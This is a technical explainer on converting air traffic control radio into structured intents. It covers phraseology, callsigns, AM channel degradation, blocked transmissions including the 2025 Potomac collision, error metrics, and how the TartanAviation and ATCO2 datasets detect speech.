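# Speech recognition and intent extraction from air traffic control radio

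## What is said on aviation radio, and what a speech-to-intent system must recover

Pilots and air traffic controllers coordinate mostly by voice, over radio channels that everyone nearby shares. A speech-to-intent system converts this audio into a structured statement of what the speaker intends or instructs, including the aircraft, the manoeuvre, and the runway, altitude or heading. It combines automatic speech recognition, which turns sound into words, with software that sorts the words into fields a computer can use. The speech is short, fast and full of numbers, and a single digit can determine where an aircraft goes. Much of it follows a prescribed phraseology.

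Who talks to whom depends on whether the airport has a working control tower.

### Airports with a tower

At a towered airport, controllers direct the radio conversation. Under *Section 3. Airport Operations* of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) manual for pilots, an arriving pilot first calls the tower from about 15 miles out, stays in two-way radio contact inside the controlled airspace around the airport, and may not land without the controller's permission, called a clearance. A pilot usually talks first to an approach controller on the way in, then to the tower controller for the runway, and then to a ground controller for taxiing. These controllers generally work on separate frequencies, and a controller says "contact" to send the pilot to the next one.

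Pilots repeat most instructions back to the controller, who can then check that they heard them correctly. This repetition is called a readback. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation, requires crews to read back the safety-related parts of a clearance, and controllers to listen for discrepancies and correct them. ICAO's *Importance of ATC Readback and Hearback* (2025), a paper that Pakistan presented at a regional meeting, explains these duties. National regulators list the items that must be read back. The list from Australia's regulator, CASA, includes runway clearances, radio frequencies, altimeter settings, levels, speeds, headings and the direction of turns.

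Under the FAA's *Section 2. Radio Communications Phraseology and Techniques*, speakers pronounce most numbers digit by digit, with "niner" for nine and "fife" for five. A heading, the compass direction in which the aircraft points, always has three digits, such as "one five zero" for 150. US airlines instead group the digits of their flight numbers, so Southwest 1648 is "Southwest sixteen forty-eight".

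### Airports without a tower

*Language Conditioning Improves Accuracy of Aircraft Goal Prediction in Non-Towered Airspace* (Sangeetha, Chiu et al., 2025) reports that 92% of airports in the United States are non-towered, meaning they have no working control tower. Pilots at these airports coordinate among themselves on the common traffic advisory frequency (CTAF), a shared channel on which they announce their position and intentions. Because there is no controller, they don't wait for landing clearances or read them back.

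The FAA's *Chapter 4. Air Traffic Control* recommends that an arriving pilot call 10 miles out, on entering each of the last three parts of the circuit around the runway, and after leaving the runway. A departing pilot should call before taxiing and before moving onto the runway. Neighbouring airports may use the same frequency, so each call should begin and end with the airport's name. Sharing a frequency also means that a receiver tuned to one airport's CTAF may pick up calls about another airport.

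These are recommendations, and radio use is less strict than on a tower frequency. The FAA's *Non-Towered Airport Flight Operations* (2023) reminds pilots that procedures at non-towered airports generally do not require a two-way radio, so an aircraft may join the traffic without transmitting. It also advises against saying "to" and "for", which listeners can mistake for part of a runway number or an altitude. Speech recognisers face the same problem, because the words sound like "two" and "four".

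Understanding most CTAF calls requires knowing the traffic pattern, the rectangular circuit that aircraft fly around a runway. After takeoff, the aircraft climbs straight ahead on the upwind leg. Beyond the runway's far end, it makes a right-angle turn onto the crosswind leg, then another onto the downwind leg, which runs parallel to the runway, opposite to the direction of landing. It then turns onto the base leg, which leads towards the runway's extended centreline, and finally onto final approach, which follows that line down to the runway. All turns are to the left unless the airport publishes a right-hand pattern. Runway numbers give the magnetic direction to the nearest ten degrees, with the last zero dropped. Runway 8 points along about 080, close to due east, and the same strip from the other end is runway 26.

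### Callsigns and ADS-B

A callsign is the name used to address an aircraft on the radio. An airline flight's callsign combines a company name and a flight number, but the company name may differ from the one painted on the aircraft. *Multimodal Deep Learning for ATCO Command Lifecycle Modeling and Workload Prediction* (2025) maps "speedbird one two three" to BAW123, a British Airways flight. A private aircraft in the United States is addressed by its type or maker, followed by its registration without the N that begins every US registration.

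Speakers shorten these names. US controllers may cut a private aircraft's callsign to its prefix and last three characters once they have established contact, and the pilot may then do the same. Neither should abbreviate when similar callsigns are on the frequency, and the FAA gives Cessna 6132F, Cessna 1622F and Baron 123F as examples of callsigns that could lead a pilot to act on someone else's clearance. Speakers on a CTAF shorten names more freely. Sangeetha and colleagues list "N123AB", "Cessna 23AB" and "Skyhawk" as three names for one aircraft, though "Skyhawk" is only a model name and could equally refer to any other Skyhawk nearby.

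ADS-B can narrow down the possible callsigns. Aircraft equipped with it automatically broadcast their identity and position, separately from anything the pilot says. Software that receives these broadcasts can match the spoken callsign against the few equipped aircraft in the area instead of every possible callsign. *ATCCaps* (2026), a speech dataset built around callsigns, takes its candidate callsigns for each recording from ADS-B data.

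### One speaker at a time

Aviation voice radio uses amplitude modulation, in which the transmitter sends a steady carrier wave and varies its strength in step with the voice. When two stations transmit at once on the same channel, a receiver may play both voices together. It also adds a tone at the difference between the two carrier frequencies, which in practice almost always differ a little, as Mobility Engineering's *Reducing Interference in ATC Voice Communication* (2009) explains. Sometimes one signal overpowers the other. Either way, a transmission may be blocked, meaning that part or all of it is unintelligible because another station transmitted at the same time. Pilots call this "stepping on" a call. The person doing it may not notice, because a radio does not receive while it is transmitting.

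The first rule of radio technique is therefore to listen before transmitting, but this does not help when two people start at the same time. In Aviation Week's *The Crosscheck*, Roger Cox, a former senior investigator at the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes such a case at San Diego on June 10, 2021. A tower controller told an arriving Southwest Boeing 737 to go around (abandon its landing) because another airliner was still on the runway. At the same moment, the Southwest pilot was asking whether there was an airplane on the runway. The question blocked the order, the crew landed, and the two aircraft came within 0.18 miles of each other horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

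The air traffic control recording from that day has the pilot's "Ah" and then the controller's order, while a commercial recording has the pilot's whole question. The words a system can recover from a blocked transmission therefore depend on which receiver supplied the audio.

### From words to fields

In *Towards Proactive Air Traffic Safety with Speech LLMs*, Chung (2026) works through a real exchange from Prague. The controller says "csa six bravo charlie contact ruzyne ground one two one decimal nine", which sends flight CSA 6BC to the ground controller on 121.9 megahertz. The pilot answers "nine one two one decimal nine six bravo charlie".

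In the standard readback given in SKYbrary's *ICAO Phraseology Reference Guide*, the pilot repeats the word "contact", the station's name, the frequency and the complete callsign. The Prague pilot left out "contact", the station and the airline, and began with a stray "nine". The frequency also runs straight into the callsign, so the words alone could be read as 121.96 followed by "bravo charlie". A system needs the controller's instruction, or a list of flights in the area, to determine that the six belongs to the callsign. It also needs to distinguish controllers from pilots, since the same phrase is an instruction from a controller and a confirmation from a pilot.

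Sangeetha and colleagues give an example of a CTAF call in which the pilot begins "Butler County traffic Cherokee 135PL three miles south of the field" and then announces that the aircraft is joining the left downwind leg for runway 8. The call gives the airport, aircraft, position and intention, as such announcements usually do. A listener needs both the position and the intention to tell that the pilot still has to cross to the other side of the runway, because the aircraft is to the south and the downwind leg for left-hand turns around runway 8 is to the north.

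The output for the three transmissions could look like this:

| Field | Controller's instruction | Pilot's readback | CTAF announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker | Controller | Pilot of CSA 6BC | Pilot of N135PL |
| Addressed to | CSA 6BC | Controller | Butler County traffic |
| Action | Contact another station | Not stated | Enter left downwind |
| Values | Ruzyne Ground, 121.9 | 121.9 | Runway 8 |
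| Reported position | None | None | 3 miles south |

System designers choose how much of this to keep. Chung extracts a callsign, a command and a value, which leaves out the name of the station. *Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (Chang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) sorts controllers' instructions into eight actions, such as altitude control, heading control and contact, each with its own slots. There are slots for the station and for any condition attached to the instruction, such as "after passing RIVER". If the output has the right altitude but omits the condition, it describes a different instruction, which the pilot should carry out immediately.

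For announcements at non-towered airports, Sangeetha and colleagues compress further, reducing each call to one intent label from a fixed list of intentions, such as landing on runway 8 or leaving the pattern to the north. The Butler County call becomes "entering downwind, runway 8". The label leaves out the distance and direction, which ADS-B can supply more exactly.

### The processing steps and their uses

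The work runs in a fixed order. A receiver first picks up audio from the frequency. A detector then separates speech from radio silence, when nobody is transmitting but the receiver may still produce noise. A speech recogniser transcribes each transmission, one continuous stretch of speech from pressing the talk button to releasing it. Next the system identifies whether the speaker is a controller or a pilot and, for a pilot, which aircraft is calling. It extracts the intent, as a command with values or as an intent label, and a person or another program uses the result. *V2TATC* (2026), which pairs controllers' radio traffic with flight tracks, follows this order as far as the callsign, detecting and transcribing speech before looking up the aircraft. Engineers call a design that transcribes first and then extracts meaning from the transcript a cascade. If transcription drops a word, it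 can only be guessed at in later steps. Chung instead uses a speech language model, a large language model that takes audio directly as input, to write the transcript and mark the speakers' roles together.

Universities, aircraft makers and software firms all build such systems. Airbus ran a public competition in 2018, and *The Airbus Air Traffic Control speech recognition 2018 challenge* (Pellegrini, Farinas and colleagues, 2018) describes two uses the organisers had in mind. Software could log every clearance for controllers, who must otherwise do it by mouse or by hand. Transcripts would help pilots, who must listen constantly for their own callsign and then remember long messages. *ForeFlight to Add AI-Powered ATC Transcriptions* (Ryan, 2026) describes a plan to give pilots transcripts in the flight app ForeFlight Mobile.

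Another use is training student controllers, who practise on simulators in which people play the pilots. *ASTRA* (2026) replaces those people with software that parses the student's instructions. Other groups want to catch wrong readbacks, or to compare what was said with what aircraft then did, as *Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control* (2026) does with surveillance data. Sangeetha and colleagues' work is intended for autonomous aircraft, which would need to predict where nearby human pilots are going. A student can repeat an instruction that the simulator got wrong, but an autonomous aircraft that extracts the wrong runway from a CTAF call may not receive another announcement in time to correct the error.

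### Counting errors

The usual measure of transcription is the word error rate (WER). Badrinath and Balakrishnan (2022), in *Automatic Speech Recognition for Air Traffic Control Communications*, define it as

WER = (S + D + I) / N

where S is the number of words the system replaced with others, D the number it deleted, I the number it inserted, and N the number of words actually spoken.

If a controller says "turn left heading one five zero" and the system writes "turn left heading five zero", it has deleted one word of six. The WER is only about 17%, but the heading is wrong. Software that expects three digits could detect the missing digit and reject the result, but software that fills in a leading zero would produce 050, which is 100 degrees away from the heading the controller gave. Substituting "two" for "five" gives the same WER but can be harder to catch, because 120 is a valid heading.

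If the system instead gets all six words right but adds an "uh", that one insertion also gives a WER of 17%, although no information is lost. Park and Yang (2026), in *An Eight-Layer Framework for Synthetic ATC Speech Generation*, object to relying on WER alone for this reason. Correcting an ordinary word lowers WER even if the callsign is still wrong, while a single wrong runway or heading can change the meaning of an otherwise accurate transcript. They therefore also measure how often operational fields such as callsign, runway and heading are preserved. Badrinath and Balakrishnan describe a related measure, the concept error rate, which is the number of misrecognised concepts divided by the total. If the two concepts in the example are the direction of turn and the heading, the missing "one" makes the heading wrong and the concept error rate 50%. But someone must first decide what counts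 as a concept, which depends on the use, and then label every recording accordingly.

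## What the radio channel does to a voice

Before a pilot's voice reaches a speech recogniser, it picks up engine noise, loses its highest and lowest frequencies, weakens with distance and sometimes overlaps with another voice on the same channel. Some words disappear as a result, and software can only guess at them.

### In the cockpit

A headset microphone sits close to the lips and cancels some of the surrounding noise, but part of the engine, wind or rotor noise still enters the signal with the voice. Engineers express the balance between the two as the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), in decibels:

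SNR = 10 log₁₀ (speech power / noise power)

At a signal-to-noise ratio of 0 dB, the speech and the noise have equal power. At 10 dB the speech has ten times as much power as the noise, and at 20 dB it has a hundred times as much.

The transmitter sends cockpit noise along with the voice, so a better receiver cannot remove it. Suppose the cockpit noise has a tenth of the speech power, a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 10 dB, and the receiver adds noise at a hundredth of the speech power. The total noise is then 0.11 of the speech power, and the SNR falls to 9.6 dB. Moving the receiver closer could raise it to 10 dB at most.

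Push-to-talk radios can also clip the first word of a transmission, which may be part of the callsign, when a pilot starts speaking a moment before the transmitter comes on. *Adapting Automatic Speech Recognition for Accented Air Traffic Control Communications* (Wee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) lists clipped callsigns among the errors that trouble military controllers.

### The radio channel and the audio band

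The transmitter now has to put the voice onto a radio wave. Civil aviation voice uses carrier waves between 118 and 137 MHz. Written as a formula, the amplitude-modulated signal is

s(t) = A [1 + m·v(t)] cos(2πf₀t)

Here A is the strength of the carrier, f₀ is the frequency the pilot selected, v(t) is the voice scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and m is the depth of modulation, from 0 to 1. If v(t) is a single tone of frequency f, multiplying this out gives the carrier at f₀ and two copies of the tone, called sidebands, at f₀ + f and f₀ − f. Each sideband has m²/4 of the carrier's power.

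The sidebands carry all the speech. With a 10-watt carrier, each sideband has 2.5 watts at full modulation but only about 0.6 watts at half modulation. If a pilot mumbles or lets the microphone slip away from the mouth, the receiver may therefore get a strong carrier but weak speech.

"Frequency band" can mean two things here. One is the radio channel, the slot a station occupies in the radio spectrum. According to Kitplanes' *VHF Com*, most of the world divides the aviation band into 760 channels 25 kHz apart. Europe has split each channel into three, 8.33 kHz apart, because the old channels were running out and an airliner at 35,000 feet over Belgium can reach receivers from Switzerland to Sweden.

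The other is the audio band, the range of sound frequencies that gets through. Kitplanes gives it as 300 to 3,000 Hz, about the same as a traditional telephone call. Manufacturers commonly specify aircraft radios for a narrower band, 350 to 2,500 Hz.

A 25 kHz channel carries the same range of voice frequencies as an 8.33 kHz channel. With sound up to 3 kHz, a transmission on 119.1 MHz extends from 119.097 to 119.103 MHz, a width of 6 kHz. A 25 kHz channel leaves 9.5 kHz free on either side, as a margin for carriers that are slightly off frequency and for imperfect filters. An 8.33 kHz channel leaves about 1.2 kHz, so radios must keep much closer to the nominal frequency.

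Other kinds of modulation resist noise better than AM, because static and interference change the strength of the received wave, which is what an AM receiver turns into sound. But in frequency modulation (FM), the stronger of two signals tends to suppress the weaker one completely, an effect called capture. Wee and colleagues say aviation uses AM because it is less susceptible to capture. According to Kitplanes, a more practical obstacle to switching is that every aircraft and ground station would have to change over at the same moment.

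### Which sounds go missing

The lower limit of 300 Hz removes the fundamental pitch of most voices. This makes speakers sound thin, but listeners miss few words because they can infer the pitch from its multiples at higher frequencies.

The upper frequency limit does more damage than the lower one. Vowels carry most of the power in speech and last 30 to 300 milliseconds (Kratchounova, 1999, *The Impact of the Simulated Digital Data Radio Communication Induced Interference*). Consonants last only 10 to 100 milliseconds, but they carry most of the information that distinguishes words. Several consonants are hisses, including "s", which has most of its energy above about 4 kHz, where the channel transmits nothing. "F" and "th" are weak, and their energy is spread over a wide range that also extends far above the limit. "Sh" starts at a lower frequency, so more of it survives.

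The letters F and S, pronounced "eff" and "ess", differ only in their hiss, and they can sound the same over a radio. B, D, P, T and several others share the vowel "ee" and differ in a brief burst at the start. Pilots avoid both problems by saying "foxtrot", "sierra", "bravo" and "delta", which also differ in their vowels and rhythm.

The channel affects some digits more than others. "Six" loses two hisses, but no other English digit has its vowel, so a listener can usually still identify it. "Five" and "nine" share a vowel, and the consonants around it in "five" are weak. "Niner" adds a syllable that the channel carries, and "tree", the prescribed pronunciation of "three", avoids the "th". In ordinary speech, a listener can work out an unclear word from the words around it, but the other digits in a heading or frequency usually do little to identify an unclear digit.

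A burst of noise can also easily cover a short consonant. Kratchounova pasted white noise over consonants in recorded words to simulate the bursts that digital data radios cause in voice receivers on the same aircraft. In one example, the noise hid the first 40 milliseconds of the "s" in "feast". Listeners identified fewer words when the burst covered a larger share of the consonant.

Other researchers have measured intelligibility with the Modified Rhyme Test, in which a listener hears a word and picks it out of six, such as "went", "sent", "bent", "dent", "tent" and "rent". *Speech Intelligibility Assessment for an Unmanned Aircraft System Voice Test Bed* (Konkel, 2024), a study for the FAA, reviews earlier results. When House and colleagues introduced the test in 1965, 18 US Air Force listeners got 35% of the words right at the lowest SNR and 96% at the highest. In 2011 Blue-Terry and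 Letowski compared rhyming words with artificial callsigns made from the spelling alphabet and digits. The spelling alphabet clearly helps. As the SNR varied, scores ranged from 40% to 77% on the rhyming words and from 66% to nearly 100% on the callsigns.

Konkel's own experiment sent speech through VHF radios and the FAA's five types of voice switch, which connect controllers' headsets to radios and telephone lines. The 17 listeners scored about 80% on the rhyme test and about 75% on a second test, in which they typed the callsign, heading and other details from realistic messages. The FAA's design standard sets 91% as normal and 75% as the minimum, but the minimum is not acceptable for operational equipment.

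These scores probably understate how well controllers understand pilots. None of the listeners had worked in air traffic control, the laboratory had fan noise, and the realistic messages used synthetic voices and also tested memory and typing. But in an earlier FAA test with recorded speech that did not pass over a radio, listeners scored 98% on the rhyming words. The listeners and rooms were different, so the gap of about 18 points is only a rough indication of how much the equipment lowers scores.

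### Distance and the receiver

VHF radio travels in nearly straight lines, so its range depends on height. AviationPros' *Aircraft communications* puts it at about 30 miles for an aircraft at 1,000 feet and 135 miles at 10,000 feet. Hangars and hills can block radio contact with an aircraft on the ground at a much shorter distance.

Two pilots taxiing at different airports that share a frequency may therefore be unable to hear each other, while a pilot flying overhead hears both. Each taxiing pilot can listen, find the channel quiet, and still transmit over the other. A receiver at one of the airports would pick up only the local pilot, so its audio would not show that the pilot overhead heard a jumble.

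In clear air, doubling the distance cuts the received power to a quarter, a loss of 6 dB. The receiver compensates by turning up its amplification, which keeps the volume steady but also amplifies the noise. A distant pilot can therefore sound as loud as a nearby one but be much harder to understand. Wee and colleagues also mention interference from other transmitters, noise from the devices and echoes of the controller's own speech. They warn that noise-removal software can make recognition worse. Much of the noise lies at the same frequencies as the speech, so a filter that suppresses the noise may also suppress parts of the speech.

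The equipment on the ground changes the volume too. Konkel reports that a test tone sent from the pilot's side at −10 dB reached the controller's headset at between −9 and −20.9 dB, depending on the voice switch. The same pilot could be nearly 12 dB quieter at one facility than at another, which matters if software later in the pipeline discards audio below a fixed volume.

### What a recorder can keep

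A digital recorder measures the signal at regular intervals. Under the sampling theorem, a recording with fₛ samples per second can represent frequencies up to fₛ/2. In *TartanAviation*, Patrikar, Dantas and colleagues (2024) recorded audio at a towered and a non-towered airport near Pittsburgh at 44,100 samples per second, enough for sound up to 22,050 Hz.

The radio channel, however, filters the pilot's voice before it is recorded, reducing everything above 3 kHz to almost nothing. An "s" and an "f" that differed only at 5 kHz therefore arrive as the same signal, and a higher sampling rate cannot separate them. In these recordings, the range from 3 to 22 kHz holds receiver noise but almost none of the pilot's speech. A rate of 8,000 samples per second, which captures sound up to 4 kHz, would have kept all the remaining speech and reduced the audio from 2.15 terabytes to about 0.4.

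The higher sampling rate is harmless in itself, but recognisers are built for a particular rate. Whisper, a widely used speech recogniser from OpenAI, takes 16,000 samples per second, as Park and Yang note. If software passes it audio with 8,000 samples per second without converting the rate, each second of speech lasts half a second, every pitch doubles, and the transcript is likely to be nonsense. Converting the audio restores the speed and pitch but leaves the frequency range from 4 to 8 kHz empty. A recogniser trained mainly on full-range recordings has learned to use the hissing speech sounds in that range, so it makes more errors without them unless its training also included real or simulated radio speech.

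Software that downsamples audio from 16 kHz to 8 kHz must first filter out everything above 4 kHz. If it only drops every second sample, noise at 5 kHz reappears at 3 kHz, where it overlaps the speech.

Many researchers get their audio from internet streams such as those archived by LiveATC. Streams compress the audio, which discards detail to save data. In the earlier FAA test that Konkel describes, the worst of five compression methods lowered the rhyme score from 98% to 90%. Some of the receivers that feed these streams scan several frequencies in turn, so they miss anything said on one frequency while tuned to another.

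### Two transmissions at once

When two stations transmit together, the receiver adds the two waves. Leaving the voices aside, it gets two carriers with strengths A₁ and A₂ and frequencies f₁ and f₂. The strength of the sum is

E(t) = √(A₁² + A₂² + 2A₁A₂ cos(2π(f₁ − f₂)t))

The two waves drift in and out of step, so their combined strength rises and falls f₁ − f₂ times a second. An AM receiver turns changes in strength into sound, so it produces a tone at that frequency.

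Suppose two pilots call at the same time on 123.05 MHz, with radios accurate to within 5 parts per million. If one carrier is 2 parts per million too high and the other 3 too low, they are 5 parts per million apart, or 615 Hz, which produces a clear whistle in the middle of the voice band. If one is 5 too high and the other 5 too low, the limits of the tolerance, the whistle is at 1,230 Hz.

What people hear depends on where they are. A receiver 2 miles from the first pilot and 20 miles from the second gets a hundred times more power from the first. It plays the first voice with a fainter whistle behind it. The second voice is garbled because the receiver shifts that voice's frequencies up and down by 615 Hz. An aircraft equally far from both pilots receives carriers of equal strength, which cancel each other 615 times a second, and may get no usable words from either. If the carriers were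 only a few hertz apart, there would be no audible whistle, and both voices might come through with a flutter.

Neither pilot hears any of this while transmitting. The one who finishes first may hear the end of the other call. If both finish together, they notice only that nobody answers.

### The 2025 collision near Washington National

On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter with the callsign PAT25 collided with a regional jet that was about to land at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), describes several ways in which information failed to reach the crews by radio.

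One controller was handling both aircraft but spoke to airplanes on 119.1 MHz and to helicopters on 134.35 MHz, so both crews could hear the controller but not each other. The helicopter crew did not hear the jet's crew agree to switch from runway 1 to runway 33, whose approach path crosses the helicopter route. The jet's crew did not hear the helicopter's position report.

The helicopter also had poor reception. Comparing the tower's recording with the helicopter's cockpit recorder shows what was lost:

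| Time before collision | Tower recording | Helicopter's recorder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 min 57 s | "circling runway three three" | "for runway three three" |
| 17 s | "PAT two five pass behind that C-R-J" | "PAT", then "C-R-J" |

Interference removed the word "circling", which could have alerted the crew that the jet, a CRJ, would not fly straight in. In the second case, one of the helicopter pilots pressed the transmit button for 0.8 seconds while the controller was speaking, and the crew did not receive the instruction to pass behind the jet. Two seconds later the instructor pilot said the aircraft was in sight and asked to keep clear of it visually, and the controller agreed. The NTSB concluded that the instructor had probably been looking at a different airplane.

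In the year before the accident, only 5 to 7% of airplanes arriving from the south had landed on runway 33. The board found that the lost words probably reinforced the crew's expectation that the jet was among the airplanes heading for runway 1. It did not list the radio problems in the probable cause or among the contributing factors. The probable cause begins with the FAA's decision to place a helicopter route so close to a runway's approach path, and it includes heavy reliance on pilots seeing and avoiding each other. Hearing the complete "pass behind" instruction might have prevented the collision, but the board did not say it would have.

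The tower recording was complete, so a speech-to-intent system working from a perfect transcript would see an instruction to pass behind the jet and no sign that the crew never received it. The helicopter's own recording is unclear in places. After repeated listening, investigators could not decide whether one reply by the pilot was "yeah" or "kinda".

The NTSB recommended that the FAA weigh the benefits and risks of putting everyone on one frequency when one controller handles both helicopters and airplanes. Pilots would hear more about each other, but they would also hear more calls that do not concern them. More people would also share the channel, and the board acknowledged that a single frequency increases the risk of simultaneous transmissions. It therefore asked for technology to alert controllers or flight crews when a transmission may have been blocked. It separately recommended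 that the military study the quality of its aircraft radios.

### Preventing and detecting blocked transmissions

According to the NTSB, no system now in use alerts controllers when two stations transmit at once. The FAA has had two relevant equipment standards for decades, following a petition in 1984. TSO-C128 covers equipment that protects against unintentional transmissions, such as those from a stuck microphone button, and radio makers have adopted it widely. TSO-C122 covers equipment that prevents simultaneous transmissions, but only one manufacturer has received approval under it since 1994. The FAA announced plans in 2012 to cancel TSO-C122 but withdrew them in July 2025, citing the Washington collision.

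Stuck-microphone protection would not have helped in that case. It cuts off a transmission that goes on too long, typically after 35 seconds in the system Konkel tested, and the helicopter's transmission lasted 0.8 seconds. A radio that blocked transmission on a busy channel might have helped, because the controller was already speaking. But such a radio cannot stop two people from transmitting over each other if they press their buttons at the same instant or are out of range of each other. It could also hold back an urgent call while someone else is chatting.

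Detecting a blocked transmission is easier than preventing one, at least in principle. A receiver with direct access to the radio signal can check for two carriers in one channel. Software that has only the recorded audio must detect the whistle the two carriers produce, but the audio filter removes it if the carriers are less than about 300 Hz or more than about 3 kHz apart. Both methods need a receiver that picks up both signals strongly enough. A controller's transmitter can drown out a distant pilot at a nearby receiver, and the controller was one of the two people transmitting in both the Washington collision and the 2021 near miss at San Diego. A detector at the tower might have missed both blocked transmissions, so useful coverage would probably need receivers at several sites or in the aircraft.

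The FAA has said that it is reviewing whether to combine helicopter and airplane frequencies, but The Air Current reports that the agency gave no timeline and did not commit to doing what the NTSB asked. The House voted 396 to 10 to pass the ALERT Act, which responds to the collision and includes sections on shared frequencies and anti-blocking technology. AVweb's *House Passes ALERT Act* (2026) reported that negotiators would next have to reconcile it with the Senate's bill, the ROTOR Act.

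## Separating speech from radio silence

For most of the day, nobody is talking on a given aviation frequency. Szöke, Kesiraju and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting English Speech in the Air Traffic Control Voice Communication*, found speech only 1 to 8% of the time on the channels they recorded at Prague and Brno in the Czech Republic. A system that sent everything to a speech recogniser would use most of its computing time on noise, and recognisers sometimes output words when they receive only noise. Equipment and software therefore remove the silence first, usually in several stages. One stage may measure the strength of the radio wave, and another may measure how loud the sound is or how closely it resembles speech. If any stage removes a pilot's call by mistake, the later stages cannot recover it.

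### The transmit button and the squelch

The push-to-talk button provides the most direct evidence of a transmission. A controller's voice equipment can log when the controller presses and releases it, which gives the exact start and end without analyzing the sound. Motlicek, Prasad and colleagues, who worked with recordings from the British and Icelandic air traffic services, report in *Automatic Speech Analysis Framework for ATC Communication in HAAWAII* that such services often cannot supply this signal. Some recordings also combine controllers and pilots in one channel. In these cases, software has to find each transmission from the audio alone.

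Even a complete log of push-to-talk presses covers only the controller's half of the conversation. The pilot's button is in the cockpit, so a ground station can detect a press only from the carrier wave of the aircraft's radio. At a non-towered airport, where there is no controller, this applies to every call. A pressed button also shows only that a transmitter is on, since a pilot may hold it down while thinking, and a stuck button may transmit only engine noise.

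Without a signal, an AM receiver turns up its amplification and plays a loud hiss. The squelch circuit mutes this hiss until it detects a carrier above a set level. The carrier continues through the pauses between words, so squelch rarely breaks a strong transmission into pieces. It may open slightly late, which clips the first syllable, or close slightly late, which leaves a burst of noise at the end.

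Squelch responds to the strength of the carrier, so it will open for a nearby pilot who mumbles but may stay closed for a distant pilot who speaks clearly. If a receiver's squelch barely opens for an aircraft 20 miles away and the owner raises the threshold by 6 dB to keep out local interference, the same aircraft must come within 10 miles to open it. The FAA recommends that pilots make their first call to a non-towered airport at that distance. If the squelch stays closed, the recording is silent, and a listener can't tell that the pilot called.

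### Loudness and the TartanAviation recordings

For the TartanAviation dataset, Patrikar and colleagues tuned a scanner receiver to the tower frequency of 121.1 MHz at Allegheny County Airport and to the CTAF of 123.05 MHz at Pittsburgh-Butler, which has no tower. Another receiver picked up ADS-B broadcasts, and software started the audio recording only when an aircraft came within 10 km.

Recording only when an aircraft with ADS-B was within 10 km, or about 6 miles, saved storage. But an arriving pilot who made the recommended call at 10 miles was still outside that circle, so the recorder was off unless another equipped aircraft was already inside. The dataset therefore probably lacks the first call of many lone arrivals. Aircraft without ADS-B could not start the recorder, so their calls were recorded only when equipped aircraft were nearby.

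Patrikar and colleagues then filtered the recordings, keeping those that were longer than 1 second and had a maximum level above −20 dB. They chose this level to keep anything louder than radio silence. They do not state what the decibels are relative to, but in digital audio it is usually full scale, the largest value the file can hold. In that case the threshold amplitude A is given by

20 log₁₀ (A / A_max) = −20, so A = 0.1 A_max

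and a recording passes if its waveform reaches a tenth of the maximum amplitude even once.

A single loud peak is weak evidence of speech. Pilots at many US airports switch on the runway lights by clicking the transmit button several times. If a click reaches half of full scale (−6 dB), a recording containing only clicks passes the peak-level test. A recording fails the test if a pilot's voice peaks at 0.08 of full scale (about −22 dB) over noise that peaks at 0.008, even though a listener would understand it easily. The voice has roughly ten times the amplitude of the noise, an SNR of about 20 dB. The receiver's automatic amplification would not always prevent this failure, because it may not fully boost a very weak signal and does not boost a soft voice.

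The filter probably removed fewer faint calls than this example suggests, because the files are long, averaging almost 4 minutes at the towered airport and almost 9 at the non-towered one. If the rule applied to whole files, one loud call was enough to keep the entire file, including any faint calls. A faint call was most at risk when its pilot was the only person talking in the recording.

Patrikar and colleagues also report how much of the audio is above the threshold:

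| Airport | Hours of audio | Hours above −20 dB | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allegheny County (towered) | 2,131.9 | 327.7 | 15% |
| Pittsburgh-Butler (non-towered) | 1,242.9 | 149.9 | 12% |
| Both | 3,374.8 | 477.6 | 14% |

It is unclear whether the totals describe the audio before or after filtering, but the file sizes suggest after. The filtered Pittsburgh-Butler data takes up 790 gigabytes, or 1,244 hours at 44,100 samples per second and 4 bytes per sample. If the totals do describe the filtered audio, about six-sevenths of what passed the filter is quieter than the threshold, and anyone who uses it needs another detector to find the calls.

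The louder 14% includes clicks and bursts of noise, and the quieter part can include faint voices, so the figure does not measure how much speech there is. It is higher than the 1 to 8% that Szöke and colleagues found, but their figure covers whole channels, while the TartanAviation recorder ran only when aircraft were close.

Patrikar and colleagues argue that the recordings capture the frequencies that are vital for speech. They show a spectrogram, a plot of sound energy over time and frequency, from part of one Pittsburgh-Butler file. When the pilot speaks, the energy rises at all frequencies, but most of all below 3 kHz. They also cite research in which listeners identified speech sounds accurately from frequencies below 4 kHz alone.

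The plot shows that the recorder kept the band that the radio channel passes, at least for one clear transmission. But the channel had already removed most of the sound between 3 and 4 kHz, so the recording cannot contain the whole range that the cited research covers. The energy below 3 kHz is weak evidence that the words are intelligible, because it comes mostly from vowels, and the plot would look similar if the consonants were missing. A better test would be to have people transcribe a sample of recordings that includes faint ones.

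### The ATCO2 pipeline

The European project ATCO2 collected more than 5,000 hours of air traffic speech, mostly from volunteers with cheap equipment. *ATCO2 corpus* (Zuluaga-Gomez, Veselý and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical set-up as an antenna, a small computer and a software radio, which uses programs to do much of the work that circuits do in a conventional receiver. The radio's software starts and ends each segment where the signal's energy changes abruptly. It does much the same job as a squelch, and the project keeps no recording of the silence between segments.

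The segments go to a server, where software converts the radio signal to audio and amplifies quiet passages, which often come from distant aircraft. This means a pilot's faint transmission may be kept when a fixed loudness threshold would have removed it.

The pipeline next estimates each recording's signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) and discards recordings that are too noisy. Before making the estimate, a voice activity detector removes the parts without speech, on a "tight" setting that lets almost no noise through. The software then estimates the SNR from the distribution of the waveform's values. Clean speech has many values near zero and a few large ones, while noise follows a bell curve, so a recording whose distribution looks more like a bell curve is probably noisier. The software does not compare the speech with the noise just before it, because the pipeline has not kept that noise. The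 earlier noise would also lack the cockpit's engine noise, which arrives only with the transmission.

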